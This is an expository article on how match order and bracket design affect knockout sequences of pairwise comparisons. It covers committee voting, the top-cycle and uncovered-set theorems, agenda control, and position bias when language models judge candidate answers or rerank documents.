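# Order effects and bracket design in knockout sequences of pairwise comparisons

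## Knockout sequences and why their order can matter

A knockout sequence is a procedure for picking one winner from many options by comparing them two at a time. The loser of each comparison drops out until one option remains. Committees use it to settle the wording of motions, sports federations use it to find champions, and engineers now use it to choose among answers or documents, with a language model deciding each comparison. It needs few comparisons and is easy to follow, but the same judges can pick a different winner from the same options when the comparisons come in a different order.

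An option is anything entered for comparison, such as a motion, a player or an answer from an AI model. A match compares two options and eliminates the loser. Each match removes one option, so *n* options need *n* − 1 matches however the organiser pairs them. Comparing every pair would take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which for eight options is 28 instead of 7.

That saving matters when each match costs money. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had language models pick the best of eight candidate solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and chess. Five differently instructed copies of a model voted on each match, and each copy answered twice. A knockout therefore took 70 queries per problem, instead of the 280 needed to compare every pair. *Joint Consistency* (2026) contrasts knockouts with methods that eliminate no options and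 use match results to give each one a score, such as the Elo ratings used in chess.

### Linear sequences and balanced brackets

In a linear sequence, the current survivor meets the next option on a list. The economist Duncan Black described this pattern in 1948 as "ordinary committee procedure" (quoted by the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2015) in *Complexities of Majority Voting*). Somebody moves a motion, somebody else moves an amendment, and the committee votes between the two. The survivor then faces the next amendment, until none remain. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) calls this the Anglo-American agenda; another common name is the amendment agenda. Miller points out that members of real parliaments vote yes or no on questions, and that the status quo is nearly always a possible outcome although nobody has moved it. Under the amendment procedure, the status quo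 enters last, when the bill as amended passes or fails.

In a linear sequence, the last option on the list has to win only one match to be chosen, while either of the first two has to win all *n* − 1.

A balanced bracket proceeds in rounds, and every option must win the same number of matches to win overall. Eight options play four matches, then two, then a final, so the winner has won three. When the number of options is not a power of two, some option has to skip a match, and Guan and Du let the last candidate on their list skip the first round. The method in *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) draws new random pairs in every round, whereas a fixed bracket determines at the start which options can meet later. *GRACE* (2026), a system in which several AI agents analyse the same data, stops its bracket at two survivors and sends both to a final check.

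### A cycle from three consistent voters

The outcome of any knockout depends on the beats relation, the list of who would win each possible match. In a committee, A beats B if a majority prefers A to B. To keep ties out of the way, suppose that the number of voters is odd, that nobody is indifferent between two options and that nobody abstains. (Mathematicians call such a complete list a "tournament", which is confusing here, since it describes every possible match and a knockout holds only some of them.)

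An option that beats every other option in a direct match is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed this test. There may be no such option, because even with only three voters the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
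| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Each voter has a consistent ranking, but voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority is a different pair each time, and no voter belongs to all three pairs. The result looks irrational only if one treats these pairs as a single person with a single ranking.

With three options there are three linear sequences, because the order of the first two options does not matter. Suppose voters back the option they prefer in each match.

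| First match | Survivor | Second match | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters last wins every time. In the first row, for example, only B can beat C, but A eliminates B before C enters. Whoever sets the order can therefore produce any of the three results without changing a vote. Whichever option wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative, as voters 1 and 2 would have preferred B when C wins.

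Entering last is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee a win. If we add an option D that loses to all the others, it loses even when it enters last. D's position can still determine the winner, though. In a balanced bracket of these four options, whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round wins overall. For example, if C meets D while A meets B, then C and A advance, and C beats A. Meeting D first keeps C away from B until B is eliminated, just as entering late did in the linear sequence.

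### When order cannot change the winner, and when it can

Now suppose all three voters rank a compromise, D, second and keep their rankings of A, B and C unchanged. D then beats each of the others by two votes to one. Miller uses an example of this kind to show that a Condorcet winner need not be anybody's first choice. The cycle among A, B and C remains, but it no longer affects the outcome, because D wins all twelve linear sequences and all three balanced brackets possible with four options.

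Whenever a Condorcet winner enters the sequence, it beats every option it meets from then on, so it cannot be eliminated. The same reasoning applies to a bracket.

If there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every option then loses to some other option, so a path can start at any option and keep moving to one that beats the last. Because the number of options is finite, the path must eventually return to an option it has already passed. If the result of every match is fixed in advance, order can therefore change the winner only when there is a cycle among the strongest options (the group that theorists call the top cycle).

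In many knockouts, match results depend partly on chance, which can make order matter even when there is no cycle. Suppose one of eight options has a 70 percent chance of winning each match against any of seven equal rivals. In a linear sequence, it has a 70 percent chance of winning overall if it enters last. If it enters first, it must win seven matches in a row, and its chance is 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent. In a balanced bracket, it must win three matches from any starting slot, which gives it a chance of about 34 percent. The bracket removes the advantage of entering late, although a lucky draw would still help if the rivals differed in strength. Chance affects sports results, and it can also be built into selection by AI judges. Guan and Du, for example, picked the winner at random when the votes on a match were tied.

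Order can also matter because a judge's verdict may depend on how the two options are presented. The match between A and B then has no single result to enter in the beats relation, and the argument for the Condorcet winner relies on there being one.

### Match order and order within a pair

Writers use "order effect" for two different things, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. Match order is which options meet, and when. Order within a pair is which of the two options the judge sees first. The three-voter cycle is purely an effect of match order, because the winner changes even though each voter's preference within every pair stays the same. Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears within the pair, can change the result even with only two options and one match.

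To counter position bias, Guan and Du showed the judge each pair in both orders and kept a preference only when the two answers agreed. This does not address the effect of the draw, which they examined separately by rerunning each problem under five random brackets.

In some systems, the order of matches and the order within each pair interact. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, asked a language model which of two documents better fitted a search query. Their method with the fewest comparisons starts at the bottom of an existing ranking, compares the last two documents, and carries the winner up to meet the next. One such pass is a linear sequence in which the document that the search engine ranked highest enters last. Qin and colleagues warn that the method "may have high dependency on input order",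 meaning match order, though in their tests the results of ten passes were not very sensitive to it. They handled order within the pair by asking twice with the places swapped, counting contradictory answers as a tie, and breaking ties by the original ranking. The newcomer in an upward pass always has the higher original rank and so wins every tie, which means that this precaution against position bias gives late entrants a small advantage.

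Wu, Shrivastava and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2025) used a single pass of this kind in *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking*, and asked each question only once to save time. They always showed the document with the lower original rank first, hoping to offset the model's bias toward whatever comes first. But the pass climbs from the bottom, so the survivor always has a lower original rank than the newcomer and appears first in every match. Regardless of content, a judge that always chose the second document would rank the search engine's top document first, and a judge that always chose the first would carry the bottom document to the top.

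Real judges are much less extreme. When Wu and colleagues dropped the second question, the share of queries for which the correct document came out on top stayed at 52 percent in one internal dataset and 54 percent in the other. This offers some reassurance, but only for short sequences, because each pass covered five documents, or four matches. The unchanged averages could also hide changes that cancelled out.

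### Judges, organisers and producers

Judges can also differ in how far ahead they look. A naive judge (voting theorists say "sincere") votes for the option they prefer in each match, ignoring later matches. In the sequence that opens with A against B, a naive voter 1 votes for A, and C goes on to win. A forward-looking judge ("sophisticated") votes for the option that leads to the final winner they prefer. A forward-looking voter 1, who likes C least, votes for B in the opening match, because B would go on to beat C and A would not.

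The judge, the organiser and the producer can all affect the result. The organiser sets the pairings or their order, and the producer creates and enters the options. In a committee, the members are the judges, the chair or the rules of procedure fill the organiser's role, and anyone who moves a motion is a producer. In sport, matches are decided by play instead of a judge, a federation makes the draw, and clubs enter teams. When engineers select among AI answers, one model typically writes the candidates, another compares them, and the engineers' software sets the pairings.

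One party can hold more than one of these roles. In some of Guan and Du's experiments, the same model wrote and judged the solutions, and a committee member who moves an amendment will usually vote on it too. The organiser also need not be a person with a preference. In the document-ranking systems, a search program that had run earlier for another purpose set the order of the matches. Order can therefore favour some options without anyone intending it, so a skewed result is not by itself evidence that somebody steered it.

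Given a beats relation and a way of judging, we can work out in theory which options could win. How often cycles occur and how people and models actually judge are empirical questions. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which researchers can assign the preferences and vary the order, and from the records of parliaments and sports competitions, where the stakes are real.

Miller observes that the record of a linear sequence shows only that the winner beat one earlier option and every later one, and that each of the others lost once. When C wins the sequence that opens with A against B, the minutes show that A beat B and C beat A. Nobody voted on B against C, so the minutes would be the same whether C was the Condorcet winner or the three options formed a cycle. To identify a cycle, a historian has to work out from other evidence how the missing vote would have gone.

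A researcher using AI judges can run the matches that a knockout leaves out. Guan and Du did this for one set of 300 chess problems, having the judges compare all 28 pairs of candidate answers to each problem.

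## Theory: which options can win when each match is judged at face value

When voters judge naively, the match between A and B has the same result whenever it takes place, a property that Curello and Sinander (2020) call history-invariance in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*. The beats relation and the order of entry together therefore determine the winner. Curello and Sinander consider history-invariance a reasonable assumption about voters who are unsophisticated or who vote to please their constituents, and they write that non-strategic voting appears to be the norm in the US Congress. Their model also applies to a single leader with inconsistent judgement whose adviser chooses which pairs to put to him.

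### Four options, any of which can win

Miller uses the following example with other labels, as do Barberà and Gerber (2017) in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Voter 2 | B | D | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B | D |

A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. All three voters prefer B to D, and the other five results are two to one. In a linear sequence, each of the four options wins under some order.

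| Order of entry | First match | Second match | Third match | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, D, C, A | B beats D | B beats C | A beats B | A |
| A, C, D, B | C beats A | D beats C | B beats D | B |
| A, B, D, C | A beats B | A beats D | C beats A | C |
| A, B, C, D | A beats B | C beats A | D beats C | D |

In the last row the committee chooses D, although every member prefers B. Economists call an option like D Pareto-dominated. D wins because A eliminates B in the first match, so B and D never meet. Accurate Democracy's *Agenda Scams & Errors* credits Phillip Straffin with a similar example in which any of four options can win, and one order leads to an option that all the voters rank below the same alternative.

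Four options can enter in 24 orders. Counting them by the option that enters last shows how much each one depends on its place.

| Last to enter | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All orders | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

If the organiser draws the order at random, A therefore wins with probability 5/12, B and C with 3/12 each, and D with 1/12. The last entrant wins in 18 of the 24 orders. C and D each beat only one option, yet C wins three times as often. C beats A, which always survives to the final match when C enters last, because A beats both B and D. D beats only C, and when D enters last, it meets C only if C entered third.

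### The top-cycle theorem

The top cycle is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group. A Condorcet winner forms the top cycle by itself. In the example, A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A, so the top cycle contains all four options. Any smaller group would include an option that loses to one outside it.

There is always exactly one smallest group. Suppose two groups met the description and neither contained the other. Each would have a member the other lacked, and those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So one group must contain the other, and the smallest lies inside all the rest.

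With naive judging, an option can win a linear sequence under some order if and only if it is in the top cycle. Curello and Sinander credit this result to Miller's *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* (1977).

The first half shows that no outsider can win. At some point a member of the top cycle enters, and if the current survivor is an outsider, the member beats it. From that match on, the survivor is always a member, because only a member can beat another member.

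The second half shows that every member can win. Take any member x, and suppose a chain starts with x, includes every option, and has each option beating the next. If the organiser enters the options in reverse order, each newcomer beats the survivor, so x wins because it enters last. For D in the example, the chain is D, C, A, B, so D wins if the options enter in the order B, A, C, D.

It remains to show that such a chain exists. Suppose the longest chain starting with x leaves out some options, and let y be any one of them. If an option in the chain beat y, inserting y just before the first later option that y beats, or at the end if there is none, would make the chain longer. This is impossible, so every omitted option must beat every option in the chain. The top cycle would then lie inside the group of omitted options, because the members of that group beat everything outside it. But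 x is in both the top cycle and the chain, so the longest chain must include every option.

Miller notes that options outside the top cycle have no effect on which option wins a linear sequence, wherever they enter. They lose to any member of the top cycle they meet, so only the order of the members relative to each other matters. In a balanced bracket, however, even an option that always loses can affect which option wins, as the earlier four-option bracket showed.

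Majority voting does not guarantee that real committees will have preferences that avoid the awkward cases. Miller reports McGarvey's 1953 theorem that every possible beats relation is the majority relation of some set of voters. Two added voters can make A beat B. One ranks A first, B second and the rest in some order, and the other ranks the rest in the opposite order, followed by A and then B. These voters cancel out on every pair except A and B. Adding two such voters for each pair of options can produce any beats relation, with *n*(*n* − 1) voters for *n* options. The theorem does not indicate how common cycles are.

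The top-cycle theorem also assumes that the organiser may choose any order, and parliamentary rules often forbid that. If D is the status quo and must enter last, only the six orders in the fourth row of the tally remain. A, B and D each win under two of them, and C cannot win, although it belongs to the top cycle.

### Why entering later never hurts

If x wins under some order, it still wins when the organiser moves it later and keeps the other options in the same relative order.

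To show that a winning option x still wins when it is moved later, it is enough to check a move of one place, past the next option y. If x was first and y second, nothing changes, because the two still meet in the opening match. Otherwise, let s be the survivor that x met on entering. Since x won, it beats s and every option that entered after x, including y. After the move, s plays y, and x meets the winner. Since x beats both s and y, it wins that match, and then it beats the remaining options. Repeating the step moves x as far back as the organiser likes.

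The number of matches an option must win also limits the places it can win from. An option entering in place *k* (from the second place on) must win *n* − *k* + 1 matches. C and D each beat only one option, so they can win only from last place. A and B each beat two, so they can win from third or last. Miller adds that without a Condorcet winner, neither of the first two entrants can win, because it would have to beat every other option. He also points out that the order of the options after the winner makes no difference, since the winner beats them all.

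The late-entry rule applies only when the other options keep the same relative order. If the organiser also reorders them, entering later can be worse. For example, B wins when it enters third in the order A, C, B, D, but loses when it enters last in the order C, D, A, B.

### Chance without a cycle

Chance can make order matter without a cycle, as the earlier example with seven equal rivals showed. Now suppose the rivals differ in strength, so that X beats Y with probability 0.6, and X and Y each beat Z and W with probability 0.9. X is the favourite against every rival, and the odds contain no cycle.

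With the order X, Z, W, Y, X must win three matches in a row, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486. With the order Y, Z, W, X, X plays only the last match. Y reaches that match with probability 0.81, and X then beats it with probability 0.6. Otherwise X meets Z or W and wins with probability 0.9. X's overall chance is therefore 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.9 = 0.657.

By the same calculation, Y wins with probability 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.19 × 0.9 = 0.495 when it enters last. Under the order X, Z, W, Y, the weaker option Y is thus slightly more likely to win than the stronger option X, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to use a knockout to find the best option.

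We can connect this with the earlier proof by drawing the result of every possible match in advance, with the right odds, and then holding the knockout. If the odds in a match do not depend on earlier matches, this does not change any option's chance of winning, because no two options meet twice. Each full set of drawn results gives an ordinary beats relation, in which moving later never hurts an option, so moving later can never lower an option's probability of winning.

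In 48.6 percent of the draws, X beats all three rivals and so wins wherever it enters the sequence. Y does so in 32.4 percent of draws, and Z or W in 1 percent. The remaining 18 percent have no Condorcet winner, so the drawn results contain a cycle even though the underlying odds do not. X wins none of these draws if it enters first and nearly all of them if it enters last, which adds 17.1 percentage points to its overall win rate.

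### McKelvey's theorem on policy spaces

Legislators often choose from a continuous range of policies instead of a short list. Political scientists represent each policy as a point in a space with one dimension per issue. In the simplest version, every voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it.

With one issue, such as the size of a single budget, the median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner. Against any larger budget, the median voter and everyone who wants less form a majority, and the reverse holds for any smaller budget. With two or more issues, a Condorcet winner exists only in the unlikely case that the voters' ideal points balance around some point so exactly that no line through it (or plane, with more than two issues) has more than half of the voters on one side.

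McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that when that balance is missing, the cycle extends over the whole space, so a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

For example, three voters are deciding on changes to the roads and schools budgets, in millions. Voter 1 wants no change, so their ideal point is (0, 0). Voter 2 wants ten more for roads, (10, 0), and voter 3 wants ten more for schools, (0, 10). The organiser starts from a modest compromise and makes three further proposals.

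| Proposal (roads, schools) | Voters who prefer it to the one before | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | | Starting point |
| (−2, 3) | 1 and 3 | Both want no change for roads, and −2 is closer to zero than 3 |
| (−2, −2) | 1 and 2 | Both want no change for schools, and −2 is closer to zero than 3 |
| (11, 11) | 2 and 3 | It is 11.0 from each one's ideal point, and (−2, −2) is 12.2 away |

The committee finishes with (11, 11), which every member likes less than the starting point. The sequence is built as in the top-cycle proof, with each newcomer beating the survivor. Three more proposals, (−10, 11), (−10, −10) and (19, 19), would win in turn and take the committee even further from what any of its members want.

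The 1976 theorem assumes that preferences depend on distance. McKelvey (1979) weakened this assumption in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, requiring only that a continuous utility function can represent each voter's preferences and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. In general, virtually all points then belong to one cycle, and an organiser can design a sequence that ends at virtually any of them, including Pareto-dominated ones. McKelvey concluded that the top cycle seems to be of little use as a rule for choosing policies, at least in the models that interest economists, because it rules out almost nothing.

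Some readers overstate the theorem by treating it as a prediction that majority voting will wander anywhere. The organiser in the example has to know all three ideal points, be free to propose anything, and find voters who will back a cut to both budgets without considering what will be proposed next. No voter wants that cut, but the route to (11, 11) requires it. Returning from (11, 11) to (3, 3) takes one unanimous vote. Feld, Grofman and Miller show geometrically that this asymmetry is general, with committees much easier to move towards the centre of their members' ideal points than away from it. They expect plausible sequences of proposals to end in the central area.

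*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies an organiser who chooses from a finite set of policies and makes each proposal after seeing the previous vote. The set is "manipulable" if, whenever the current policy is not her favourite, she can find another that both she and a majority prefer. Each vote can then replace the current policy with one she prefers, so with *n* policies she needs at most *n* − 1 votes to reach her favourite. The main result is about forward-looking voters, but the paper notes that the same strategy would produce the same outcome with voters who ignore later proposals.

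### Matches that need more or less than a simple majority

Some bodies require a two-thirds majority, and a few let a minority of votes pass a decision. With such a quota, a match may have no clear winner. If five voters split three to two, neither option reaches a quota of four, and both reach a quota of two. A further rule must then settle the match.

One solution is to decide every unclear match by a fixed ranking, such as one that orders policies by how close they are to the status quo. Curello and Sinander point out that changing the quota then only changes the beats relation. The top-cycle theorem and the late-entry proof apply to the new relation unchanged.

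Barberà and Gerber study a rule under which the earlier option stays only if it reaches a quota of votes; otherwise the later one replaces it. The tie-breaking rule of Qin and colleagues works the same way, with a quota of two answers out of two. With a quota rule like this, order can matter even when there are only two options. Suppose three of five voters prefer A to B. If the quota is four, whichever option enters second wins. If the quota is two, whichever enters first wins, so moving later can hurt. The proof given above fails here because the result of the match depends on which option enters first.

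Barberà and Gerber assume forward-looking voters, so their findings may not hold when each match is judged at face value. Their condition for a result that no order can change does hold. It requires one option to reach the quota against every other option, while no other option reaches the quota against it. With naive voters, such an option survives every match. Conversely, an option that wins under all orders must win when it enters first, so it must reach the quota against every other option. It must also win when it enters second, behind any rival, so that rival must fall short of the quota against it.

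Raising the quota makes it harder for an option to reach it against every other option, while lowering the quota makes it harder to keep every other option below it. Barberà and Gerber show that, of all quotas, simple majority makes the result independent of order for the largest set of possible voter preferences.

Simple majority loses this distinction when order matters. In another of their examples, relabelled here, two voters rank the options P, Q, R, two rank them Q, R, P, and one ranks them R, P, Q. P beats Q three to two, Q beats R four to one, and R beats P three to two. The forward-looking results below are Barberà and Gerber's, and the naive ones come from working through the six orders.

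| Votes needed out of five | Possible winners, forward-looking voters | Possible winners, naive voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, R | P, Q, R |
| 2 | P, Q | P, Q |
| 3 (simple majority) | P, Q, R | P, Q, R |
| 4 | P, Q | P, Q, R |
| 5 (unanimity) | P, Q, R | P, Q, R |

A quota of two gives the organiser less choice than simple majority does, whether voters are naive or look ahead. A quota of four does so only if voters look ahead. If they are naive, the order Q, P, R still makes R the winner, because Q gets only two votes against P, and P then gets only two against R.

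Barberà and Gerber conclude that unanimity always gives the organiser the most choice, but that no single quota always gives the least. Under unanimity with forward-looking voters, any option can win unless every voter prefers the same alternative to it. With naive voters, an option can win even when every voter prefers the same alternative. In the four-option example, under unanimity and the order B, A, C, D, no survivor gets all three votes against the next entrant, so D wins again.

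## Theory: what changes when judges look ahead

Forward-looking judges consider which final winner each match would lead to, so they need to know how later matches would go. They can work this out by backward induction. They start with the last match, where each judge can simply back the option they prefer because nothing follows. Once they know how every possible last match would end, they can work out the match before it, and so on back to the first.

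According to Miller, Robin Farquharson pioneered the analysis of such voting in *Theory of Voting* (1969), but he used a different method, repeatedly eliminating strategies that could never do better than some alternative. McKelvey and Niemi's *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures* (1978) formalized backward induction, and Rodney Gretlein showed in 1983 that the two methods give the same winner.

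### Working back from the last match

In the four-option committee of the previous section, A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. Suppose the options enter in the order A, B, C, D. In the last match, D would lose to A or B but beat C. The voters can use this to work out the earlier matches.

| Match | Final winner if the first option survives | Final winner if the second survives | How the committee votes |
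|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | A | D | For A, by two to one |
| B against C | B | D | For B, unanimously |
| A against B (opening match) | A | B | For A, by two to one |

A therefore wins, whereas D won under naive voting. The result changes because of voter 3, who likes C best and D least. A naive voter 3 helps C beat A, but C then loses to D. A forward-looking voter 3 votes for A instead.

The minutes of this meeting would show A beating B, C and D in turn, as a Condorcet winner would, although two of the three voters prefer C to A. When voters look ahead, the recorded winner of a pairwise vote may not be the option the majority prefers.

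### A shortcut

With eight options, there are 127 points at which the committee might have to vote. Shepsle and Weingast (1981) give a much quicker method in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, a conference paper that appeared in a journal in 1984. The method starts with the last option to enter, which always stands, and works towards the front of the list. Each earlier option stands only if it beats every option already standing. If it fails, its place goes to the option that holds the place after it. The option in first place on the list at the end wins.

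| Order of entry | Tests, from last to first | Forward-looking winner | Naive winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D stands. C loses to D. B beats D and stands. A beats B and D and stands. | A | D |
| A, B, D, C | C stands. D beats C and stands. B beats D and C and stands. A loses to C. | B | C |
| B, D, C, A | A stands. C beats A and stands. D loses to A. B loses to A. | C | A |

In the third row, neither B nor D stands, so C takes the first place although it enters third.

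Moulin proves the shortcut by induction in a 1986 paper on choosing a winner from a beats relation. The method is right for the last match. For an earlier match between a survivor *s* and a newcomer *y*, suppose the method is right for everything that follows. Whichever option survives will then win overall if it beats every option standing later, and otherwise the next option standing will win. If neither *s* nor *y* beats all the later standing options, this vote makes no difference. If only one does, the voters are choosing between it and the next option standing, which it beats, so it wins. If both do, the voters are choosing directly between *s* and *y*. In each case, the method picks the option that wins overall.

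Miller reports that whenever naive and forward-looking voting give different winners, a majority prefers the forward-looking one. This follows from the shortcut. The naive winner beats every option that enters after it, so it always stands. An earlier option can replace it only if that option also stands, which requires beating the naive winner. Some voters can still be worse off. Under the order B, D, C, A, looking ahead changes the winner from A, voter 1's first choice, to C, their last.

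### Entering early becomes the advantage

In this example, the last entrant alone determines the forward-looking winner. The order of the other three makes no difference.

| Last to enter | Forward-looking winner, in all six orders | Orders in which the last entrant wins with naive voters |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 6 of 6 |
| B | A | 4 of 6 |
| C | B | 6 of 6 |
| D | A | 2 of 6 |

If the organiser draws the order at random, A wins with probability 1/2, B and C with 1/4 each, and D never. These chances are fairly close to those with naive voters (5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12). The effect of position changes completely, because the last entrant, which usually wins with naive voters, never wins when voters look ahead.

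When voters look ahead, the last entrant cannot win unless it is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, some option beats it, and the latest such option to enter will defeat any later option it meets before the final vote, because voters can see that those options would lose to the last entrant. Miller concludes that in legislatures, where the status quo usually enters last, members who look ahead generally find the status quo easier to change than naive members do if there is no Condorcet winner.

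More generally, if *x* wins under some order, it still wins when the organiser moves it earlier without reordering the others. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* credits this result to Moulin and to a 1990 paper by Joon Pyo Jung, and extends it to a wider family of procedures.

To prove it for a linear sequence, it is enough to show that *x* still wins after moving one place forward, past the option *y* just ahead of it. Since *x* won, it beats every option standing after it, and *y* failed its test. If *y* failed because of one of those later options, it still fails after the move, and nothing else changes. If *y* failed only because it loses to *x*, it now stands, since *x* no longer comes after it, but *x* beats *y* as well as the later standing options, so *x* stands too. The options further forward failed before and must now beat the same options, and possibly *y* as well, so they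 fail again. Repeating the step moves *x* as far forward as the organiser likes.

This is the reverse of the late-entry rule for naive judges. An organiser who wants to help an option therefore has to know whether the judges look ahead, because the same move can help the option in one case and harm it in the other. For example, in the order B, D, A, C, option C wins if the judges are naive but loses if they look ahead. Moving C from last to third in the order reverses both results.

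### Which options can still win

No order makes D win against forward-looking voters, because B covers D. Option X covers option Y if X beats Y and also beats everything Y beats. B beats both D and C, the only option D can beat. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers, which here means A, B and C. Moulin gives an equivalent test, in which an option is uncovered if and only if it can reach every other option in at most two steps, either by beating it or by beating something that beats it. D fails this test because it needs three steps to reach B, through C and A.

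A covered option cannot win. Suppose *y* covers *x* and *x* wins. Then *x* beats every option standing after it, and so does *y*. If *y* enters after *x*, then *y* stands, and *x* cannot stand because it loses to *y*. If *y* enters before *x*, then *y* beats *x* and everything standing after *x*, so *x* is not the first option standing.

This also rules out Pareto-dominated options, such as D. If every voter prefers *y* to *x*, anyone who prefers *x* to a third option must also prefer *y* to that option, so *y* covers *x*.

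Looking ahead can greatly reduce the number of options that can win. Moulin considers options numbered 1 to *n*, where each option beats all those with higher numbers, except that *n* beats 1. This exception puts every option in the top cycle. With ten options, an organiser facing naive voters could make any of them win, but only 1, 2 and 10 are uncovered.

Being uncovered is necessary for winning but not always sufficient. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) gives the exact condition, and the options that meet it form the Banks set. Call a group of options ranked if its members can be ordered so that each beats all those below it. An option is in the Banks set if it heads a ranked group and no option outside the group beats every member.

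The shortcut explains why. The options left standing at the end form a ranked group with the winner at the top, and no outsider beats them all, because one that did would have stood too. Conversely, given any such group, the organiser can enter its members last, in order from highest-ranked to lowest. Each member then stands, every outsider fails, and the top-ranked member wins.

In the four-option example, the Banks set is A, B and C, the same as the uncovered set. A is in it because A heads the group of A and B, and no other option beats both. C beats A but not B, and D beats neither. In the same way, B qualifies by heading the group of B and C, and C by heading the group of C and A. D can head only two groups, D alone and D with C, and B beats every member of both.

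The two sets can differ when there are more options. In a seven-option example from Moulin, relabelled here, V beats P, Q and R and loses to X, Y and Z.

| Option | Beats V and | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| X | P and Q | R |
| Y | Q and R | P |
| Z | R and P | Q |

V is uncovered, since it can reach X through R, Y through P and Z through Q. But P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, so a ranked group headed by V can include at most two of these three. Whichever two it includes, X, Y or Z beats the whole group, so V cannot win under any order.

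Banks also proves that without a Condorcet winner, at least three options can win. The last entrant then always loses, so no option wins under every order, and there are at least two possible winners. Suppose there were only two, *x* and *y*, with *x* beating *y*. Because *x* does not cover *y*, some option *z* loses to *y* and beats *x*. If *x* enters last and *z* just before it, both stand. Then *x* cannot win because it loses to *z*, and *y* cannot win because it loses to *x*, so there must be a third winner. Even when voters look ahead, the organiser therefore has a choice of winner unless the rules restrict the order. For example, if D is the status quo and must enter last, A always wins, whereas naive voters could choose A, B or D.

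The same reasoning limits what an organiser can do in McKelvey's policy space. In the earlier budget example, the organiser led three naive voters from (3, 3) through (−2, 3) and (−2, −2) to (11, 11). If the voters know the whole list in advance, they reject (−2, −2) because it would lose to (11, 11) in the final vote. Voters 1 and 3 prefer (−2, 3) to both (11, 11) and (3, 3), so (−2, 3) wins. With such voters, no order of these four proposals can produce (11, 11), because every voter prefers (3, 3) to it.

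### Why the procedure matters

Forward-looking voters choose from the top cycle under any procedure that consists of majority votes between two courses of action, provided every option has some way to win. Moulin credits this result to McKelvey and Niemi. If we work backwards from the final vote, a member of the top cycle can be replaced as the expected winner only by another member.

The narrower limits depend on the linear sequence. Many European parliaments instead vote on complete proposals one at a time and adopt the first that wins a majority. Miller shows that forward-looking voting under this procedure gives the same winner as naive voting in a linear sequence with the order reversed. Suppose the committee considers D, C, B and A in that order. If D and C were both rejected, A would beat B, so the vote on C is a choice between C and A, which C wins. The first vote is then a choice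 between D and C, and D wins, although everyone prefers B to D.

Looking ahead therefore does not always prevent Pareto-dominated results. In *Sequential pairwise voting*, Osborne (2025) likewise finds that some procedures allow such results in equilibrium, but that procedures in which votes successively eliminate options do not.

### What voters need to know

Voters who look ahead must know how the others will vote. Under the order A, B, C, D, voter 3 can change the winner from D to A by looking ahead, even if the other two are naive. Now suppose only voter 3 is naive. If voter 1 realises that voter 3 will back C against A, voter 1 supports B in the opening match and B wins. If voter 1 wrongly expects voter 3 to look ahead, voter 1 supports A. C then beats A and D beats C, so the committee again chooses D, which every member likes less than B.

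The shortcut may also need the result of every possible match, and much of a knockout's appeal is that it avoids that work. Looking ahead therefore makes most sense when the judges already know each other's preferences, as members of a small committee might. Miller doubts that voters will always be willing or able to make the calculations when there are many options.

They also need to know the order. Suppose A meets B first, and a coin toss then decides whether C or D enters next. If B survives, it wins either way. If A survives, the winner is A if C comes next and D if D comes next. Voters 1 and 3 both rank A above B and B above D, so each must choose between a certain B and an even chance of A or D. Their rankings don't settle this choice, which depends on how much they like each option. If either prefers the certain result, B wins.

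As with naive voters, ties cause little trouble if a fixed ranking of the options breaks them. But if the rule favours the current survivor, the same tied pair can be decided differently at different stages, because when voters look ahead, a match may really be a choice between two other options. The shortcut then no longer applies, and voters have to work through the possible matches with the tie rule included.

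The sequence must also be binding. Under the order A, B, C, D, the committee chooses A, but voters 2 and 3 would then like to replace it with C. If the rules gave C one more match at the end, forward-looking voters would account for it from the start, and B would win. Without a Condorcet winner, some majority always has a reason to reopen the decision, so the committee can rely on the original calculation only if it can commit to stopping.

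The list of options must also be fixed in advance. Forward-looking voters can resist a sequence of votes that leads to a bad outcome only if they know which proposals are still to come. If the organiser chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, voters also have to predict the organiser's choices.

Backward induction also assumes that voters cannot make enforceable deals. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer C to A, and as a majority they could keep C in the sequence to the end. But voter 2 prefers D to C, and so has a reason to break the agreement in the last match. Miller makes the same point about members who trade votes on separate issues.

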